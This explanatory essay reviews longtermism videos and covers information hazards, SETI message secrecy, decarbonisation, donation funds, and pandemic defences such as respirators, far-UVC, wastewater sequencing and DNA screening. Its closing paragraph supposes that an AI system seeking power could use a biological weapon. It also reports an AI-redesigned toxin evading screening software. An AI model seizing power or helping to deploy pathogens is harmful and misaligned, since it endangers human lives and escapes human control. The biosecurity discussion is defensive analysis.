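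Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee and led the revision, took up the question of dangerous content in October 2026. He accepts that nobody can withdraw a message once copies have spread, and that people may have to decide whether to release it before they understand its hazards. He still concludes that secrecy is riskier than disclosure and that openness should remain the default. His most damaging point for the film's proposal is that other observatories need to know where to look to confirm a signal, so the raw data, or the means to collect it, would probably be widely available before anyone knew that it contained a message. A committee might still delay publishing a translation, but it would be too late to hide the signal.

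### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards*. The term covers only true information, so a false rumour does not count, however harmful. It includes information that has not spread yet, because the chance that it will is also a risk.

Liu and Writer, in *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, shorten the term to "infohazard". Following a 2020 lecture by the researcher Anders Sandberg, they distinguish three types:

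- **Direct hazards** harm a person who simply learns the information. Serious cases are rare outside fiction, such as the Monty Python joke so funny that everyone who hears it dies.
- **State-of-mind hazards** cause harm by changing what someone feels or expects. A spoiler ruins a book only for a person who wants to read it, and a team that believes it will lose may stop trying.
- **External hazards** allow someone to harm other people, through malice or incompetence. Yudkowsky calls these "exfohazards".

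The third group includes the instructions for the antimatter bomb, military plans, and any discovery that would make it easier to build an uncontrolled AI. The main real example is a simpler way to make fentanyl, which someone published anonymously in the 1990s. Illegal laboratories used it to produce much more of the drug. Liu and Writer say only that this contributed to the later rise in overdose deaths, since many other things contributed as well.

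Much of the film is about how secrecy goes wrong. After the Second World War, the US government published a general account of how its scientists had built the atomic bomb. A later edition left out a few sentences about a problem that had nearly stopped the reactors from working, and Soviet researchers noticed the omission and realised the problem was important. Decades later, the US military found that it had kept a material for some of its nuclear weapons so secret that nobody could make it properly any more, and engineers took years to solve the problem. At Chernobyl, the operators ran a risky test without knowing about design flaws that the Soviet government had already identified.

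Liu and Writer advise people who discover something dangerous to consider telling a trusted person or organisation before they tell the world. Their model is computer security, where researchers often warn a company about a flaw and give it time to find a fix before they publish. The delay has to be short, because a criminal may find the same flaw. Liu and Writer also ask who should decide what stays secret, and warn that people lose trust when they feel others are hiding information from them. They suggest that public discussion of information hazards should continue but stick to general ideas.

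This is a more cautious view of secrecy than the one in the alien film, and it exposes a weakness in the plan to seal a message away for decades. A software company can use the delay to fix its product, but Barnett and Writer do not explain what the committee would do with its extra decades except debate again. The story of the missing sentences also suggests that announcing that a message existed but was too dangerous to read would set off a race to record it.

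Liu and Writer do not mention biological research, although it provides one of the standard examples of an information hazard. Bostrom uses the term "data hazards" for cases in which specific data is dangerous. According to the summary in *Types of information hazards*, the examples are a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

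## What the videos recommend, and how it compares with biosecurity practice

According to the top comment on the first longtermism video, the world is too chaotic for anyone to foresee what effects an act will have in a million years. If that is right, all advice about the long-term future is worthless, including advice about preventing pandemics. Rational Animations gave three replies in its 2022 film about MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, drawing largely on the book.

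### Three replies to the objection

The first reply is that people have tried to influence the distant future before and succeeded. Thucydides meant his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, and people still read it. In 1784 a French mathematician teased Benjamin Franklin with the idea of investing money for 500 years and letting the interest build up for good causes. Franklin liked the idea, and in 1790 he gave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, a total of about $135,000 in today's money. The cities could spend three-quarters of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 the gift had grown to $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia.

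This answers the commenter only in part. MacAskill picked people whose plans worked, and most of those whose plans failed have been forgotten. Two centuries is also only one five-thousandth of a million years. Even over that period, Franklin could not have predicted the result closely, since the same sum grew to more than twice as much in one city as in the other. A book or a bequest can also last for centuries without anyone knowing whether it made the world better overall, which was the commenter's real question.

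The second reply is more useful. People don't have to foresee everything an action will do if it is robustly good, meaning that it turns out well in far more possible futures than it turns out badly. A driver can sensibly wear a seat belt without knowing when or how a crash will happen. However, this test counts futures without weighing how good or bad the outcomes are. An action that helps slightly in 99 futures and ends civilisation in the hundredth would pass despite being a terrible idea. A sceptic would also ask how anyone can count good and bad outcomes so far ahead.

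The third reply is that people today have unusual influence. If the economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would become 10^86 times larger, which hardly seems possible, so the present period of fast growth must be brief. Humanity is also more connected than ever, and it would lose that if it spread to stars so far apart that messages took years to arrive. MacAskill compares civilisation to a ball rolling over rugged ground, where a small push can decide which valley it settles in. That is a good reason to think people can have large effects on the future, but not that they can predict those effects, because such sensitivity to small pushes sounds a lot like the chaotic world the commenter described.

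Extinction provides a better answer than any of these, though the script does not spell it out. Most effects of an action may fade or get lost among other causes, but extinction is permanent, so people who want to prevent it need to predict only what might kill everyone in the next century or so. They also have to assume that the future would be worth having, which the channel's later film on s-risks gives some reason to doubt.

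### Decarbonisation

The film's main example of a robustly good policy is decarbonisation, the replacement of fossil fuels with cleaner energy. According to the script, pollution causes 3.6 million premature deaths a year by making cancer, heart disease and respiratory disease more common, so cleaner energy would save many lives soon, whatever happened later. It would also limit climate change. Work on clean energy would speed up a good kind of technological progress, making long-term stagnation less likely. Fossil fuels left in the ground would also be available to the survivors of a collapse, who might need them to industrialise again.

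The narrator credits MacAskill with choosing the example and using it as a baseline for judging other ways to improve the long-term future. The narrator lists the separate benefits without attribution, although the argument about collapse also comes from the book, and then adds that it is "really hard to see in what future it might turn out to be bad".

The health benefits are the strongest part of the case for decarbonisation, and the argument about collapse is the weakest. The script says that "even a small amount" of fossil fuel would be extremely useful to survivors. But if a small amount is enough, they would probably have it anyway, because companies stop mining long before they reach the last seam. Whether survivors could get at the fuel matters more. People with picks and hand pumps could dig coal from near the surface but could not drill for oil under the sea, so decarbonisation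 would help them mainly by saving shallow deposits that companies would otherwise have used up. Some large open-cast coal mines contain such deposits, so the benefit may be real, but it depends on which mines close first, which the script does not discuss.

Climate change is also a strange main example for a film about the survival of civilisation. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would expect the film to spend more time on them than on coal.

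### One sentence on pandemics, and a link to a fund

The film's one sentence on pandemics suggests that policies to prevent them "may be at least as robustly positive" as decarbonisation, but names none.

The video's description, which survives in Lifeboat Foundation's *Can we make the future a million years from now go better?*, invited viewers to donate to the Longtermism Fund, where experts chose the grants. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) reports that the fund announced its first four grants in December 2022, totalling $175,000: $70,000 to an AI research centre, $60,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio, $30,000 to a team working on longtermism in general and $15,000 to work on nuclear weapons policy. Viewers who donated that autumn therefore supported pandemic prevention almost as much as AI safety.

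The fund later shifted towards AI, as the channel did. It became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and in 2024 it gave over half its money to civil society groups helping to draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* has now closed to new donations. Its managers explain that a public fund needs sustained attention and that they are better at advising major donors. More than 2,000 people had contributed since August 2022, and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million. The final round of grants includes only donations that arrived by 30 September 2026. Longview directs donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers the same risks, though Longview has not evaluated it in depth.

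The film's only specific advice about money is therefore out of date. Writer has since agreed with a critic that, in the channel's film with ControlAI, general advice would probably have aged better than an appeal for one organisation.

### What specialists propose

Specialists have developed policies against pandemics, some of them quite concrete, but the channel does not appear to have described or endorsed any of them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie set out one of the most ambitious plans in an interview with 80,000 Hours. At the time, he ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the channel.

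Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival within his lifetime at 1 to 3 per cent. That is high compared with the 2022 forecasting tournament, where median estimates of the chance of extinction from a biological cause ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. Forecasters in the tournament also gave a range of 1 to 3 per cent, but for a much milder event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

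One danger Snyder-Beattie has in mind is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including many who had been working towards such organisms, warned that nobody should make them. Snyder-Beattie used to put the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 per cent, but now thinks it may be down to 0.25 per cent because nearly all the scientists in the field have turned against making them. These estimates are guesses, but they suggest that persuading a small number of researchers can be a very cheap way to reduce risk.

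If prevention fails, vaccines will probably come too late to stop the first wave. Health organisations hope to produce a new vaccine within 100 days, but the omicron variant of Covid infected about 80 per cent of China's population in six weeks. Snyder-Beattie's plan is meant to keep people alive and essential services running in the meantime. It has four "pillars": protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical treatments. The first two rely on the fact that no pathogen, even an engineered one, can get through a wall or a good filter.

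**Protective equipment.** Snyder-Beattie wants governments or philanthropists to stockpile elastomeric respirators, reusable masks that seal against the face with flexible silicone. A good one removes about 99 per cent of particles from the air. If it also filters exhaled air, two people wearing them reduce the particles that pass between them by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100). Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles. The masks last about 20 years in storage, and the filters last for six months of use.

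Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, had paid about $50 for each of his masks, but Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that mass production could bring the price down to $10. At that price, masks for all 340 million people in the United States would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over their 20-year lifetime. That is less than 2 per cent of the $10 billion a year he says the country spends on missile defence. The main doubt is whether people would wear them properly for months. Beards break the seal, condensation builds up inside, and health workers dislike masks that muffle their speech. Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week.

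**Cleaner indoor air.** People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need safe buildings. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres. According to SecureBio's *Physical Defenses*, these lamps can be placed on walls and ceilings to quickly inactivate bacteria and viruses without significant health risks to the people below. In 2022, a team that included the physicist Kenneth Wood tested such lamps in a room-sized chamber. The lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to replacing all the air 184 times an hour. US health officials recommend at least five air changes an hour.

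Researchers have tested the lamps in a chamber but still lack large trials in ordinary buildings such as schools. No regulator has to approve the lamps, so manufacturers have little reason to pay for those trials. Snyder-Beattie supports more research but doubts that anyone could install the lamps everywhere within two years. For an emergency he prefers things that already exist in large quantities, such as fans, air filters and the glycol vapour used in theatrical fog machines. In experiments in the 1940s, glycol vapours reduced airborne germs by a factor of up to 10,000, but he expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, because fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. At the time of the interview, nobody was working full-time on testing these improvised methods.

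**Wastewater sequencing.** Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients have unexplained symptoms. That would fail against a pathogen that spread for years before it made anyone ill, as HIV did. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, therefore sequences the genetic material in sewage from more than 20 sites across the United States and looks for anything unusual, whether or not anyone is ill. It has found that influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city.

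The method is still slow. Snyder-Beattie expected it to detect a new virus by the time about 1 per cent of the population had caught it (more than three million people, if it had spread evenly across the United States). Detecting it at 0.1 per cent would take roughly ten times as much sequencing. The system could give people time to put on masks before most of them caught a disease with a long incubation period, but he doesn't expect it to contain an outbreak.

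**DNA synthesis screening.** Snyder-Beattie says most of his programme's budget goes to prevention, which includes work on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This makes it harder for an attacker who already has all the necessary information to get the DNA itself.

In early 2026, no US law required DNA suppliers to screen orders, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. President Biden had ordered federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. President Trump replaced that order with one that would have covered other researchers too, but officials missed the deadline for writing the new rules. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. In September, *Anthropic report* (Gounder,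 2026) still listed DNA screening among the gaps in the rules.

The software also has weaknesses. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told 80,000 Hours that a Microsoft team had used AI to redesign a known toxin, and that the screening systems then in use missed some of the new versions. The team never made the toxin, so it could only predict that the altered versions would work.

Respirators seem the best value of these measures, because the technology already exists and would also help against an ordinary flu pandemic. They pass the film's test for a robustly good action at least as well as decarbonisation does, since it is hard to think of a future in which stockpiling them would do much harm.

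### How AI affects biological risk

The main worry about AI and pandemics is that chatbots could give a would-be attacker the expert help that only large state programmes used to have. Researchers disagree about how close this is, partly because AI systems do much better on written tests than novices using these systems do in a laboratory.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers why particular experiments went wrong, a practical matter that textbooks seldom address. Moulange said that expert virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent. Teams of experts scored around 40 per cent. The result surprised people who had expected practical know-how to remain a barrier for years, but a written test cannot measure manual skill.

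The non-profit Active Site tested that more directly by asking 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with a chatbot from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Transformer reports that 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and that the chatbots made no significant difference. But only about nine people across both groups completed those tasks, which is too few to reveal a modest benefit on that measure. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

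In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the participants' conversations with the chatbots. It found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, so inexperience was not all that held the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the original result much less reassuring, although nobody can tell from old transcripts how many novices would have succeeded with a better assistant. A week earlier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, had argued that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because some kinds of misuse need only basic skills.

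Other recent evidence is mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a full design task. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. The company blocked them, though Gounder points out that no law required it to.

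The best reason for doubt is that very few people seem to want to do this. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people, such as a disgruntled virologist with an AI assistant, than about novices. They also thought the most useful precautions, including DNA screening and better public health services, had little to do with AI.

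Snyder-Beattie also raises the possibility that an AI system trying to take power might use a biological weapon itself, since a disease would not harm it. Good defences would make that strategy less attractive. For someone who agrees with the channel that AI is the greatest danger, a stockpile of respirators is therefore partly a safeguard against AI. The protection would be limited, because Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that a hostile AI could combine a pathogen with cyberattacks or drones, and his plan is not designed to withstand those.
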